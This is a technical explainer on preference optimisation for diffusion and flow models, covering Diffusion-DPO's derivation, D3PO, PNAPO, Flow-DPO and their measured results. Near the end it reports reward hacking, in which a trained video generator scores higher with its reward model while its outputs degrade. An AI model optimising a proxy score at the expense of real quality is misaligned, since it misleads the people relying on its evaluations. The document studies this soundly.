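# Offline direct preference optimisation for diffusion and flow models

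## Diffusion models, preference pairs and the DPO objective

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a generative model on human choices. The training data are pairs of outputs for the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. DPO adjusts the model directly on those pairs, without first building a separate model of what people like. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The same year, Wallace and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models, which produce an output by removing noise step by step, and called the result Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion models now underlie state-of-the-art generators of images, audio and video, according to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026). The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 applied Diffusion-DPO to their large base models, according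 to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024).

DPO uses the probability that a model assigns to a given output. This probability is easy to compute for a language model but impractical to compute for a diffusion model, so Diffusion-DPO uses the model's noise-prediction error instead. Much of the dispute over the method is about what is lost in this substitution. The rest is about whether a model can learn as much from a fixed set of pairs as from fresh samples of its own.

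### Forward noising, the denoiser and the sampling chain

Let x_0 be a clean sample (an image or, in many text-to-image systems, a compressed code for one) and let ε be Gaussian noise of the same size. Forward noising mixes the two:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

The timestep t sets the proportions of sample and noise. At t = 0 the sample is clean; as t rises, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows, until at t = T almost nothing of the sample remains. This rule has no learned parameters. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, defined it as a chain of T = 1,000 small additions of noise. Because a sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, those additions combine into the single formula above, which gives the noisy sample at any timestep directly from x_0.

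The denoiser, written ε_θ(x_t, t, c), is a neural network with parameters θ. Its inputs are a noised sample, the timestep and the prompt c, and its output is an estimate of the noise in the sample. One training step takes a sample from the dataset, draws a timestep and some noise at random, forms x_t, and changes θ so as to lower the squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

This step does not generate an image. The error cannot reach zero, because many different clean samples could have led to the same x_t. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best possible denoiser returns the average of the noise over all of them.

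Generation is slower because each step needs the result of the one before, so the steps cannot run in parallel. The sampling chain starts from pure noise. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise ε_θ, which gives an estimate of the clean sample, (x_t − σ_t ε_θ) / α_t. The chain moves part of the way towards that estimate, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats at the next lower timestep until t = 0. At high-noise steps the estimate is a blurry average, and the chain determines the overall layout before later steps add the detail. The original design called the network 1,000 times for every image.

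Flow models follow the same plan with simpler coefficients. In the rectified-flow case t runs from 0 to 1, and

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε, with velocity v = ε − x_0

As t grows, the state moves in a straight line from data to noise with velocity v. The network v_θ is trained to predict this velocity, again with a squared-error loss. To generate, the sampler starts at t = 1 and takes small steps against the predicted velocity, from x_t to x_t − Δ v_θ for step size Δ, and needs no fresh noise. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran such a sampler with as few as 10 steps in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. A velocity prediction also implies a noise prediction, x_t + (1 − t) v_θ, so a flow network can be treated as a denoiser.

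### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Denoising training teaches a model to imitate its data. Text-to-image models train mostly on uncurated pictures from the web, and *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) finds that their outputs often differ from what people want as a result. One remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues denoising training on chosen good samples. Preference data also include examples of what to avoid, which SFT lacks. A preference pair consists of a prompt c, a winner x_w and a loser x_l. Pick-a-Pic v2, a public dataset used for training in much of this research, has about 900,000 pairs for some 58,000 distinct prompts.

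To learn from such pairs one needs an account of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every output has a scalar score, or reward, r(c, x), and that the chance of one output beating another depends on the difference of their scores:

P(x_w beats x_l) = sigmoid( r(c, x_w) − r(c, x_l) ), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

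Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to win, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, and DPO depends on this property. The model treats disagreement between two raters as random scatter around one shared score. This is a simplification, and Liu and colleagues list people's diverse and often conflicting preferences among the field's open problems.

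### The reward objective and its optimum

The older route from pairs to a better model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers first fit a reward model, a network that computes r(c, x), by making the observed choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. They then tune the generative model p_θ by reinforcement learning to maximise

E[ r(c, x) ] − β KL( p_θ ‖ p_ref )

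with the average taken over outputs x that p_θ itself generates. Here p_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before tuning. The KL divergence is the average of log( p_θ(x|c) / p_ref(x|c) ) over those same outputs; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The penalty is there because a reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and a generator under no restraint tends to drift towards outputs that exploit the proxy's errors.

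This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

p_opt(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) exp( r(c, x)/β ) / Z(c)

where Z(c) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into

β log Z(c) − β KL( p_θ ‖ p_opt )

The first term does not depend on θ, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when p_θ equals p_opt. The best model is therefore the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward.

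β determines how steeply that factor rises with reward. If the reference model produces two images equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal model favours the better image by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Lai and colleagues write that a small β increases reward but reduces diversity and stability, while a large β keeps the model safe and close to the reference model.

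The formula alone does not make p_opt usable, because Z(c) is a sum over every output the reference model could produce, and there are far too many to enumerate. RLHF uses reinforcement learning because there is no direct way to sample from p_opt.

### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO reads the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(c, x) = β log( p_opt(x|c) / p_ref(x|c) ) + β log Z(c)

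Any model p_θ whose outputs lie within the range of the reference model is thus the optimum for some reward, and that reward can be computed from the two models, apart from the term in Z(c). The term is the same for every output of a given prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two outputs of the same prompt. So it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains neither a reward model nor Z(c):

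L_DPO = −log sigmoid( β log[ p_θ(x_w|c) / p_ref(x_w|c) ] − β log[ p_θ(x_l|c) / p_ref(x_l|c) ] )

averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Each β log[ p_θ / p_ref ] is an implicit reward, and the quantity inside the sigmoid, the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, is the preference margin. When training begins the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Gradient descent then widens the margins. The force on each pair is proportional to 1 − sigmoid(margin): one half at the start, about 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, and close to 1 for a pair that the model ranks firmly the wrong way round. Pairs that the model already orders well soon stop contributing.

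In effect, DPO fits a reward model by the same logistic regression as RLHF, except that the generative model is also the reward model. Its equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum and assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the choices, that the pairs cover the outputs that matter, and that log p_θ(x|c) can be computed.

### Why a diffusion model has no ready likelihood

For a language model this last requirement is trivial. Text is a sequence of tokens, and the network outputs a probability for each token given the ones before it. The log-likelihood of a whole answer is the sum

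log p_θ(x|c) = Σ_i log p_θ(token_i | earlier tokens, c)

and a single pass of the network over the finished answer delivers every term exactly.

A diffusion model assigns probabilities to steps of the sampling chain. It gives a Gaussian distribution for x_(t−1) once x_t is known, and the probability of one complete chain is a product of such factors. But a given image could lie at the end of any number of chains, and its likelihood is the total over all of them:

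p_θ(x_0|c) = ∫ p(x_T) p_θ(x_(T−1)|x_T, c) … p_θ(x_0|x_1, c) dx_1 … dx_T

Every intermediate state has as many dimensions as the image. For the 32 × 32 colour photographs on which Ho and colleagues tested their model, with T = 1,000, the integral runs over about three million variables. In principle, the deterministic form of the sampler avoids this integral by allowing a change-of-variables calculation along a single path. Lai and colleagues judge that calculation too computationally intensive for DPO and add that gradients taken through a whole sampling trajectory can vanish or explode.

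The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The idea is to stop looking for the chains that might have produced x_0 and to use the chains that forward noising produces from it, which cost nothing to draw. Averaging the log-probability ratio of the model's chain to the forward-noising chain gives a number that can never exceed the true log-likelihood. Because all the distributions involved are Gaussian, that number reduces to denoising errors:

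log p_θ(x_0|c) ≥ constant − Σ_t w_t E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

The noise schedule determines the weights w_t. The term at a single random timestep, suitably scaled, gives an unbiased estimate of the sum, so there is no need to evaluate every term. A model that denoises an image well has a high lower bound on that image's likelihood, and Diffusion-DPO bases its implicit reward on this link.

DPO needs differences of log-likelihoods, but the difference between two ELBOs does not bound the difference between the corresponding log-likelihoods. The gap between an ELBO and the true log-likelihood measures how far the forward-noising chains differ from those by which the model itself would reach x_0, and it can vary between images and between models.

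The weights raise a separate problem. Ho and colleagues trained their model with the weights w_t from the likelihood bound, then again with every weight set to one. Equal weights made the bound slightly worse, at 3.75 bits per dimension against 3.70, but made the images much better. FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, fell from 13.51 to 3.17. Anyone who uses denoising errors in DPO therefore has to choose between weights that give a better likelihood bound and weights that give better images.

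### Offline and online training

The DPO loss does not specify where the preference pairs come from. Offline training uses a dataset fixed before training, such as Pick-a-Pic, whose images may come from older or different models. Online training draws samples from the current or a recent version of the model and scores them as training proceeds, usually with a reward model or an automatic check. Liu and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between relevance and ease of collection, because a model's new outputs show its current faults, while stored ones are easy to obtain and can be reused. For diffusion models, generating new samples takes much more compute than reusing stored images, because each new sample requires a run of the sampling chain, whereas a stored image can be noised to any timestep in one operation. Reinforcement learning methods for diffusion models mostly work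 online.

### Measures used in the comparisons

Four automatic measures recur in the experiments:

- PickScore is a reward model trained on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic.
- HPSv2, the second version of the Human Preference Score, is a reward model trained on a different collection of human comparisons.
- ImageReward is a third reward model of this type, with a much wider range of scores.
- GenEval uses object detection to check whether an image has the objects, counts, colours and positions that the prompt asked for.

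The metrics' scales differ enough that comparing raw gains can mislead. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Diffusion-DPO raised the average PickScore of the image generator SDXL from 0.2203 to 0.2256 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, and its average ImageReward from 0.51 to 0.76. Other papers give a win rate, the share of prompts on which the tuned model's image outscores the starting model's, so 50% means no change. Kang and colleagues ran Diffusion-DPO on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the tuned model won on 80.4% of Pick-a-Pic test prompts by PickScore and 69.2% by ImageReward. PickScore somewhat favours models tuned on Pick-a-Pic because it was trained on preferences from the same raters. GenEval does not have that bias, but it does not measure beauty, and online methods often train on it directly.

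## The case for training offline on denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO replaces the log-likelihoods in the DPO loss with noise-prediction errors on the two stored images. Wallace and colleagues derived this form through a series of substitutions, which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write out in full in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*. Some of the substitutions are exact, some replace a quantity with a bound, and one is an approximation that may err in either direction.

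### From images to whole chains

Write x_(0:T) for a whole sampling chain, from pure noise x_T down to the image x_0, and x_(1:T) for its noisy part. The probability of an image is impractical to compute, but that of a single chain is only a product of Gaussian factors. Diffusion-DPO therefore restates the reward objective for chains. It introduces a reward R(c, x_(0:T)) for a whole chain, and defines the reward of an image as the average of R over the chains by which the model could have arrived at that image:

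r(c, x_0) = E[ R(c, x_(0:T)) ], with x_(1:T) drawn from p_θ(x_(1:T)|x_0, c)

With this definition the average reward of the model's images equals the average reward of its chains, so the reward half of the objective carries over exactly. The KL penalty does not. By the chain rule for KL divergences,

KL between chains = KL between images + E[ KL( p_θ(x_(1:T)|x_0, c) ‖ p_ref(x_(1:T)|x_0, c) ) ]

*A Diffusion Model Framework for Unsupervised Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) derives the same identity for a model with a single noising step. The last term cannot be negative, so the divergence between chains is at least as large as the divergence between images, and penalising the former instead of the latter gives a lower bound on the original objective. The last term measures how much the tuned and reference models differ in their routes to the same image, so the new penalty applies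 to a change of route even when the images stay the same.

### The implicit reward as an average over chains

From here the algebra of ordinary DPO applies, with chains in place of outputs. The best distribution over chains is the reference model's, multiplied by exp( R/β ) and rescaled to sum to one. Solving for R, and averaging over the chains that end in x_0, gives

r(c, x_0) = β E[ log( p_θ(x_(0:T)|c) / p_ref(x_(0:T)|c) ) ] + β log Z(c)

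Both operations are exact for the chain objective. The term in Z(c) again cancels between winner and loser, which leaves

L = −log sigmoid( β E[ log( p_θ(x_w,(0:T)|c) / p_ref(x_w,(0:T)|c) ) − log( p_θ(x_l,(0:T)|c) / p_ref(x_l,(0:T)|c) ) ] )

The expected log-ratio in this loss equals the log-ratio in the original DPO loss, log( p_θ(x_0|c) / p_ref(x_0|c) ), plus the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over denoising paths to x_0. An image's implicit reward can therefore rise because the tuned model has become more likely to produce the image, or because it now reaches the image by different paths.

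Every factor here is easy to compute for a given chain, but a preference dataset contains only images. Getting a chain for a stored image would require sampling from p_θ(x_(1:T)|x_0, c), the distribution over the noisy states the model would have passed through to generate that image. The sampler runs from noise to image, and its endpoint cannot be chosen in advance. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) describes this sampling problem as intractable.

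### Forward noising in place of the model's own chains

Diffusion-DPO replaces the model's own chains with the ones that forward noising produces from x_0. This substitution is an approximation, and the resulting implicit reward can be higher or lower than the true one. Averaged over forward-noising chains, log p_θ(x_(0:T)|c) is the model's ELBO for x_0 plus a term that depends only on the noising rule. The same term appears for the reference model and cancels, so the implicit reward becomes β times the difference between the trained model's ELBO and the reference model's.

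Lu and colleagues object that forward noising draws its noise independently of the image, whereas in real sampling each starting noise leads to a particular image. Their variant, PNAPO, stores the starting noise of every generated image in the dataset and uses it instead of a random draw. The size of the error in practice has to be measured separately.

The next move is exact. The distribution of pure noise, p(x_T), is the same for both models and drops out of the ratio, so the log-ratio of two chains is a sum of T terms, one for each step:

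log( p_θ(x_(t−1)|x_t, c) / p_ref(x_(t−1)|x_t, c) ), for t = 1, …, T

A sum of T terms is T times their average, so the quantity inside the sigmoid equals βT times an average over a timestep drawn uniformly at random.

That average is still inside the function −log sigmoid, so using a single random timestep would give a biased estimate of the loss. To avoid this, the derivation moves the average outside the function. Because −log sigmoid is convex, as *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) notes in its version of the derivation, Jensen's inequality applies: the function's value at an average never exceeds the average of its values. The new loss is therefore an upper bound on the old one.

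Suppose a pair has a margin of 3 at one timestep and −1 at another, and the two timesteps are equally likely. The average margin is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. The losses at the separate timesteps are 0.05 and 1.31, which average 0.68. The bound is loose where margins vary a lot between timesteps. Minimising the bound also changes what the model learns, because a large positive margin at one timestep no longer makes up for a negative margin at another.

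For a given timestep and noised image, one average remains, over the next state x_(t−1). It has an exact answer. The trained model, the reference model and the forward-noising rule all give Gaussian distributions for x_(t−1) with the same variance, so the expected log-ratio reduces to squared distances between their means. Each of those distances is a known weight times a squared noise-prediction error. The result is the Diffusion-DPO loss:

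L = −log sigmoid( −βTω_t [ ( ‖ε^w − ε_θ(x_t^w, t, c)‖² − ‖ε^w − ε_ref(x_t^w, t, c)‖² ) − ( ‖ε^l − ε_θ(x_t^l, t, c)‖² − ‖ε^l − ε_ref(x_t^l, t, c)‖² ) ] )

averaged over pairs, timesteps and noise draws. Here x_t^w and x_t^l are the noised winner and loser, and ε^w and ε^l are the noises that went into them. The first round bracket is negative when the trained model denoises the winner better than the reference model does, and the second is positive when it denoises the loser worse. Both changes widen the margin. Kang and colleagues call the reference model's error minus the trained model's a timestep-wise implicit reward.

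The weight ω_t comes from the noise schedule, but Kang and colleagues observe that earlier implementations treated it as a constant. This also departs from the derivation, because with equal weights the implicit reward is a reweighted difference of denoising errors rather than a difference of ELBOs. Ho and colleagues did, however, get better images with equal weights.

The derivation gives a reason to expect this loss to behave like DPO, and a formula that takes little compute to evaluate. It does not prove that lowering this loss lowers the DPO loss on images, because the chain objective and Jensen's inequality each introduce error in a known direction, but the direction of the error from the forward-noising approximation is unknown.

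### One training step

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, and Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, both print the training loop of a variant of the method. The two loops share a core with Diffusion-DPO:

1. Draw a prompt with its winner and loser from the dataset, and draw one timestep t.
2. Noise both images to that timestep with the forward-noising formula.
3. Run the trained denoiser on both noised images, then the reference denoiser on the same two inputs.
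4. Compute the four squared errors, the margin and the loss.
5. Update the trained model by gradient descent, with no gradient through the reference model.

In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) draw separate noise for the winner and the loser, while Fu and colleagues use one draw for both. Both choices are consistent with the derivation, because the expected value of a difference does not depend on whether its two terms share their randomness. A shared draw should make the comparison less noisy, because random variation common to both errors cancels.

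As a worked example, let βTω_t = 50 and let the reference model's error be 1.00 on both noised images. After some training, the trained model's error on the winner has fallen to 0.98 and its error on the loser has risen to 1.01. The square bracket in the loss is then

(0.98 − 1.00) − (1.01 − 1.00) = −0.03

and the margin is −50 × −0.03 = 1.5. The model's implied probability that the winner beats the loser is sigmoid(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20, down from 0.69 at the start. Two thirds of the margin come from better denoising of the winner and one third from worse denoising of the loser. The loss depends only on the total, so it would be just as low if the winner's error had risen to 1.02 and the loser's to 1.05.

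Li and colleagues show that the gradient amounts to a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning. Each update takes a descent step on the winner's denoising error and an ascent step on the loser's, and multiplies both by

βTω_t × ( 1 − sigmoid(margin) )

In the example, this multiplier is 25 when training begins and about 9 once the margin reaches 1.5. The coefficient βTω_t therefore sets how quickly a pair counts as settled and also scales the whole gradient. Li and colleagues argue that this coupling makes the method hard to tune.

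Real runs use a much larger coefficient than 50. Li and colleagues give 2,500 as a typical value for T = 1,000. At that value, an error difference of 0.0006 produces the same margin as 0.03 did in the example, and the changes in the example would produce a margin of 75, at which the gradient practically vanishes. They argue that the large coefficient makes the multiplier volatile and the updates too big, and that existing methods compensate with gradient clipping and learning rates around 10⁻⁸. The volatility is probably the more important problem, because AdamW, the optimiser that Kang and colleagues used, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, which would largely cancel a constant factor.

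### The cost of a step and of a run

A training step runs the denoiser four times, and only the two runs of the trained model need a backward pass. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The whole step is therefore equivalent to about eight forward passes, compared with three for a step of SFT on a single image. Generating a fresh pair with a 50-step sampler takes 100 forward passes before training on the pair can begin. Faster samplers narrow this gap. Lai and colleagues report that one family of them, DPM-Solver, keeps high quality with about 10 to 15 steps, so a pair would take at least 20 to 30 passes.

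Kang and colleagues reproduced the 2023 training run with the original paper's hyperparameters. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 for 1,000 updates, with 2,048 pairs in each update, a learning rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and β = 5,000. (Values of β in the thousands usually include the factor T.) The run used about two million pairs, a little over two passes through the dataset, and took about eight million denoiser evaluations. Sampling two million fresh pairs at 50 steps per image would have taken about 200 million. However, no online method needs that many fresh samples, so the saving per pair does not carry over directly to a whole run.

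Lu and colleagues timed Diffusion-DPO on two newer and larger image generators, using a machine with eight Nvidia H800 processors. Training took about 250 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 422 for FLUX.1-dev, or roughly 31 and 53 hours on that machine. Both are flow models, so the loss uses velocity errors instead of noise errors. The gains were modest. On 3,200 prompts, the median score on HPSv2.1, an updated version of the HPSv2 reward model, rose from 30.75 to 31.13 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and from 30.50 to 30.84 for FLUX. GenEval rose by 0.01 for both models.

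PNAPO took 21 and 35 GPU-hours to train and scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on the same measures. Each PNAPO step uses the same four denoiser evaluations, so the twelvefold reduction in GPU-hours must come mainly from training on fewer examples in total. These figures exclude the generation of PNAPO's 40,000 training images, but the comparison still suggests that standard Diffusion-DPO needs much of its compute because it learns slowly from each pair.

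### D3PO: preferences over sampled chains

Another way to apply DPO to a diffusion model is to keep the sampling chains, as D3PO does. The D3PO paper, *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, also 2023), treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. Each decision is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image, given the prompt, the timestep and the current noisy image. The model's Gaussian distribution for that step gives the probability of the choice. Because the actual chain is kept, this probability is exact and forward noising is unnecessary.

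People can judge only the finished image. One could apply the DPO loss to the whole denoising chain at once, but training would then have to hold the gradients for all of its states in memory together. Yang and colleagues report that a usual chain has 20 to 50 states and that each needs about 6 gigabytes, even when training changes only a small set of added weights. The total is more than 100 gigabytes of GPU memory.

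D3PO avoids this by training on one step at a time. It assumes that if a person prefers the final image of one chain, every step of that chain is better than the corresponding step of the other. Yang and colleagues compare this to game-playing programs that credit each move in a won game equally. The loss for a step has the familiar form:

−log sigmoid( β log[ p_θ(x_(t−1)^w|x_t^w, c) / p_ref(x_(t−1)^w|x_t^w, c) ] − β log[ p_θ(x_(t−1)^l|x_t^l, c) / p_ref(x_(t−1)^l|x_t^l, c) ] )

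After Jensen's inequality is applied, the Diffusion-DPO loss, like D3PO's, is a logistic loss on one step of a chain and rewards the correct order at every timestep. The methods differ mainly in where the noisy states come from. D3PO uses states the model visited and the next state the sampler drew. Diffusion-DPO creates its states by noising a finished image, and averages exactly over the next state.

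Because of this difference, D3PO must store every intermediate state of every image, so it cannot use Pick-a-Pic, which kept only the finished pictures. Yang and colleagues generated new images in each round of training. In their experiments with human feedback, the model from one round became the reference model for the next. To improve how well images matched their prompts, they generated two images for each of 4,000 prompts in each of 10 rounds, and 16 people judged the results, for a total of about 40,000 comparisons for one model.

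The labels seem to have been worth the effort. In a test of four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 300 prompts, raters preferred the D3PO images 55.7% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the untuned model and 11% for a model fine-tuned only on the preferred images. D3PO also made malformed hands less common when people marked the faulty images; no automatic score was available for this task. The experiments did not include Diffusion-DPO, so they do not show whether the gain came from the real chains or the fresh images.

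### The argument for fixed pairs

Supporters of offline training make four main claims. The most practical is that training requires no rollouts, or runs of the sampling chain. *PopAlign* (2024), a study of fairness in image generation, gives this as the reason the Diffusion-DPO objective trains efficiently. Lu and colleagues also cite the engineering burden of an online system. They recommend offline training when limits on compute, delay or engineering effort rule out online reinforcement learning, though they accept that online methods can align a model strongly.

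Another argument for offline training is that it needs no reward model during training. Kang and colleagues write that methods built on reward models often suffer from over-optimisation, in which the trained model drifts towards outputs that score well because of the reward model's errors. Reward models are also expensive to build for new purposes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a reward model for deformed characters in images, which would require a large collection of deformed and normal images made from identical prompts.

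Even in offline training, a reward model may have chosen the winners. Lu and colleagues used HPSv2.1 to label the pairs for PNAPO, and they warn that the choice of reward model can steer outputs towards its biases. But because the reward model scores only a fixed set of images, the generator cannot be rewarded for new images that the reward model wrongly rates highly. It can still learn errors in the existing labels.

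Offline pairs can also be reused, which matters because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Kang and colleagues, for example, used the same Pick-a-Pic pairs to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three different preference losses and with SFT.

Lei and colleagues also adapted the preference-pair format to personal safety settings, with a dataset of 44,100 pairs for 1,000 simulated users. For each sensitive concept, they made one image from an unsafe prompt and one from a safer rewriting of it. Given the unsafe prompt, the safe image is the winner for a user who bans the concept and the loser for a user who allows it. The Diffusion-DPO loss stays the same, except that both denoisers receive a description of the user as an extra input. This partly relaxes the assumption that one score applies to everyone. However, a language model inferred the simulated users' preferences from attributes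 such as age, religion and health.

The remaining claim is that offline training is stable because it resembles ordinary supervised learning. Each step computes squared errors at a random timestep, as in pretraining, and the data do not change as the model changes. The evidence for stability is mixed. When Kang and colleagues cut β from 5,000 to 1,000, the average win rate against the untuned model stayed at about 69%. When they raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁸, the model collapsed and the win rate fell to 24%. Fu and colleagues found that the denoising error on the winners can rise during training, which is another sign of instability. Offline training avoids the instability caused by changing data, but the loss can still damage a model when the updates are too large.

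### What the implicit reward requires

The denoising error can serve as an implicit reward only under certain conditions:

- There must be a sound reference model. The reward is a difference from the reference model's error, so training has to run a second denoiser on every noised image. The reference must also remain a competent generator. When Kang and colleagues replaced it with the current model every 32 updates, the tuned model lost its ability to produce plausible images. They prevented this by freezing the reference once it had moved a set distance from the pretrained model.
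- The noising rule must be known. Forward noising has to give the state at any timestep in one operation, and each step of the sampling chain needs a known Gaussian distribution, or the log-ratio will not reduce to squared errors. Li and colleagues point out that flow models with a deterministic sampler do not meet this condition until one adds randomness to the sampler.
- The denoiser must still be a regression model for noise. Its error says something about likelihood only if its output at every timestep is an estimate of the average noise. A network that has since learned to jump from noise to a finished image in one or two steps no longer makes such estimates. Diffusion-DPO itself can also weaken this condition, because it deliberately raises the error on losers and sets no upper limit to it.
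- The pairs must lie near what the model can generate. DPO changes the relative probabilities of outputs that the reference model already produces, and it has little basis for judging an image that the reference model would almost never make. Forward noising is also a doubtful substitute for the model's own chains when those chains would hardly ever end in the image in question. PNAPO has an even stricter form of this requirement: Lu and colleagues state that they cannot tune Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on pairs that FLUX generated, because a stored starting noise belongs to the model that used it.

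## The same objective for flow models

Replacing each noise error in the Diffusion-DPO loss with a velocity error adapts the method to flow models, which include Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and many recent video generators. The replacement introduces a factor that depends on the timestep, and keeping or dropping this factor changes the results substantially.

### From noise error to velocity error

In rectified flow x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε and v = ε − x_0. The true noise, and the noise implied by the network's velocity, are therefore

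ε = x_t + (1 − t) v and ε_θ = x_t + (1 − t) v_θ

Subtracting and squaring gives

‖ε − ε_θ‖² = (1 − t)² ‖v − v_θ‖²

This holds for any prediction. The factor is 0.81 at t = 0.1, 0.25 at t = 0.5 and 0.01 at t = 0.9. When t is near 1, the input is almost pure noise, so even a poor velocity estimate gives nearly the right noise estimate.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, put this identity into the Diffusion-DPO loss and called the result Flow-DPO:

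L = −log sigmoid( −(β_t/2) [ ( ‖v^w − v_θ(x_t^w, t, c)‖² − ‖v^w − v_ref(x_t^w, t, c)‖² ) − ( ‖v^l − v_θ(x_t^l, t, c)‖² − ‖v^l − v_ref(x_t^l, t, c)‖² ) ] )

with β_t = β(1 − t)². The coefficient equals β for clean data and vanishes at pure noise. They also trained a second version, which replaces β_t with a constant β.

A velocity prediction also implies an estimate of the clean sample, x_t − t v_θ, whose squared error is t² times the squared velocity error. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Timestep Weighting* that choosing between noise, velocity and clean-sample errors amounts to choosing a weight for each timestep. Relative to the squared velocity error, the weights are (1 − t)², 1 and t² respectively, so noise errors give more weight to low-noise steps and clean-sample errors give more weight to high-noise steps.

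### The video experiments

Liu and colleagues began by collecting human judgements. They ran 16,000 prompts through 12 text-to-video models, which gave 108,000 videos, and paired these into 182,000 triplets of one prompt and two videos from different models. Paid annotators compared the videos in each triplet on three dimensions, with ties allowed:

- visual quality, which covers what a still frame can show, such as sharpness and detail;
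- motion quality, which covers stability between frames and natural movement;
- text alignment, which covers how well the video matches the prompt.

The team used these judgements to train a reward model, VideoReward, which scores each dimension separately. On a separate benchmark, its scores matched human preferences on about 74% of the pairs that were not ties. The team then used VideoReward to relabel the generator's training pairs, choosing the video with the higher average of the three scores as the winner. They later used the same model to evaluate the results, so a high win rate shows that the generator learned to produce videos that VideoReward scores highly, including any that it scores wrongly.

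The generator was an internal flow model with a billion parameters. Training lasted one epoch with β = 500 and changed only a small set of added weights (LoRA), because training all the weights could degrade the model or make it collapse.

Flow-DPO had two rivals that also train on fixed data. One was SFT on the winners. The other was reward-weighted regression, which imitates every sample but gives better ones more weight:

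L_RWR = exp( r(c, x_0) ) ‖v − v_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

The optimal model under the reward objective is the reference model reweighted by this exponential, with β absorbed into the reward. The weights are always positive, so the model imitates even bad samples a little, and nothing pushes it away from them. Liu and colleagues left out the (1 − t)² factor here too, because results were better without it.

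The table gives each method's win rate against the untuned model, in per cent, on the VideoGen-Eval prompt set. The last column is the total score on VBench, an automatic video benchmark that does not use VideoReward.

| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 83.19 |
| SFT | 61.27 | 76.13 | 46.35 | 82.31 |
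| Reward-weighted regression | 59.05 | 69.70 | 48.35 | 82.27 |
| Flow-DPO, β_t = β(1 − t)² | 88.44 | 91.23 | 28.14 | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 90.95 | 81.01 | 68.26 | 83.41 |

SFT and reward-weighted regression gave similar, mostly modest gains. Both versions of Flow-DPO changed the model much more, but the version with the translated schedule lost to the untuned model on text alignment in 72% of cases. Its VBench quality score also fell from 84.37 to 81.52, even though VideoReward rated its visual quality above the untuned model's 88% of the time. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that outputs score well with the reward model while getting worse, and they report visible artefacts. With a constant β, text alignment improved and the VBench quality score hardly changed, at 84.19.

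The pattern recurred on TA-Hard, a set of prompts with complex content. The text-alignment win rate was 73.24% with a constant β and 38.03% with the schedule, compared with 57.75% for SFT and 55.71% for reward-weighted regression. But the schedule had the higher motion-quality win rate on all three prompt sets, and on TA-Hard it also had the higher visual-quality win rate, at 84.29% to 77.46%.

In a further experiment, the labels depended only on text alignment. The schedule then improved alignment, with win rates of 55.95% on VideoGen-Eval and 71.83% on TA-Hard, but a constant β reached 65.49% and 84.51%. The model can therefore learn text alignment under the schedule, but it learns less than with a constant β, and its alignment gets worse when the labels also reward visual and motion quality.

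### Why the translated schedule did worse

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The main one is that β_t controls how strongly the model is tied to the reference model. The tie is weak at high noise, so training prioritises alignment at those timesteps, and the model overfits the objective there and becomes vulnerable to reward hacking. The second, which they give after varying β, is that unequal coefficients cause uneven training across timesteps that share one set of weights.

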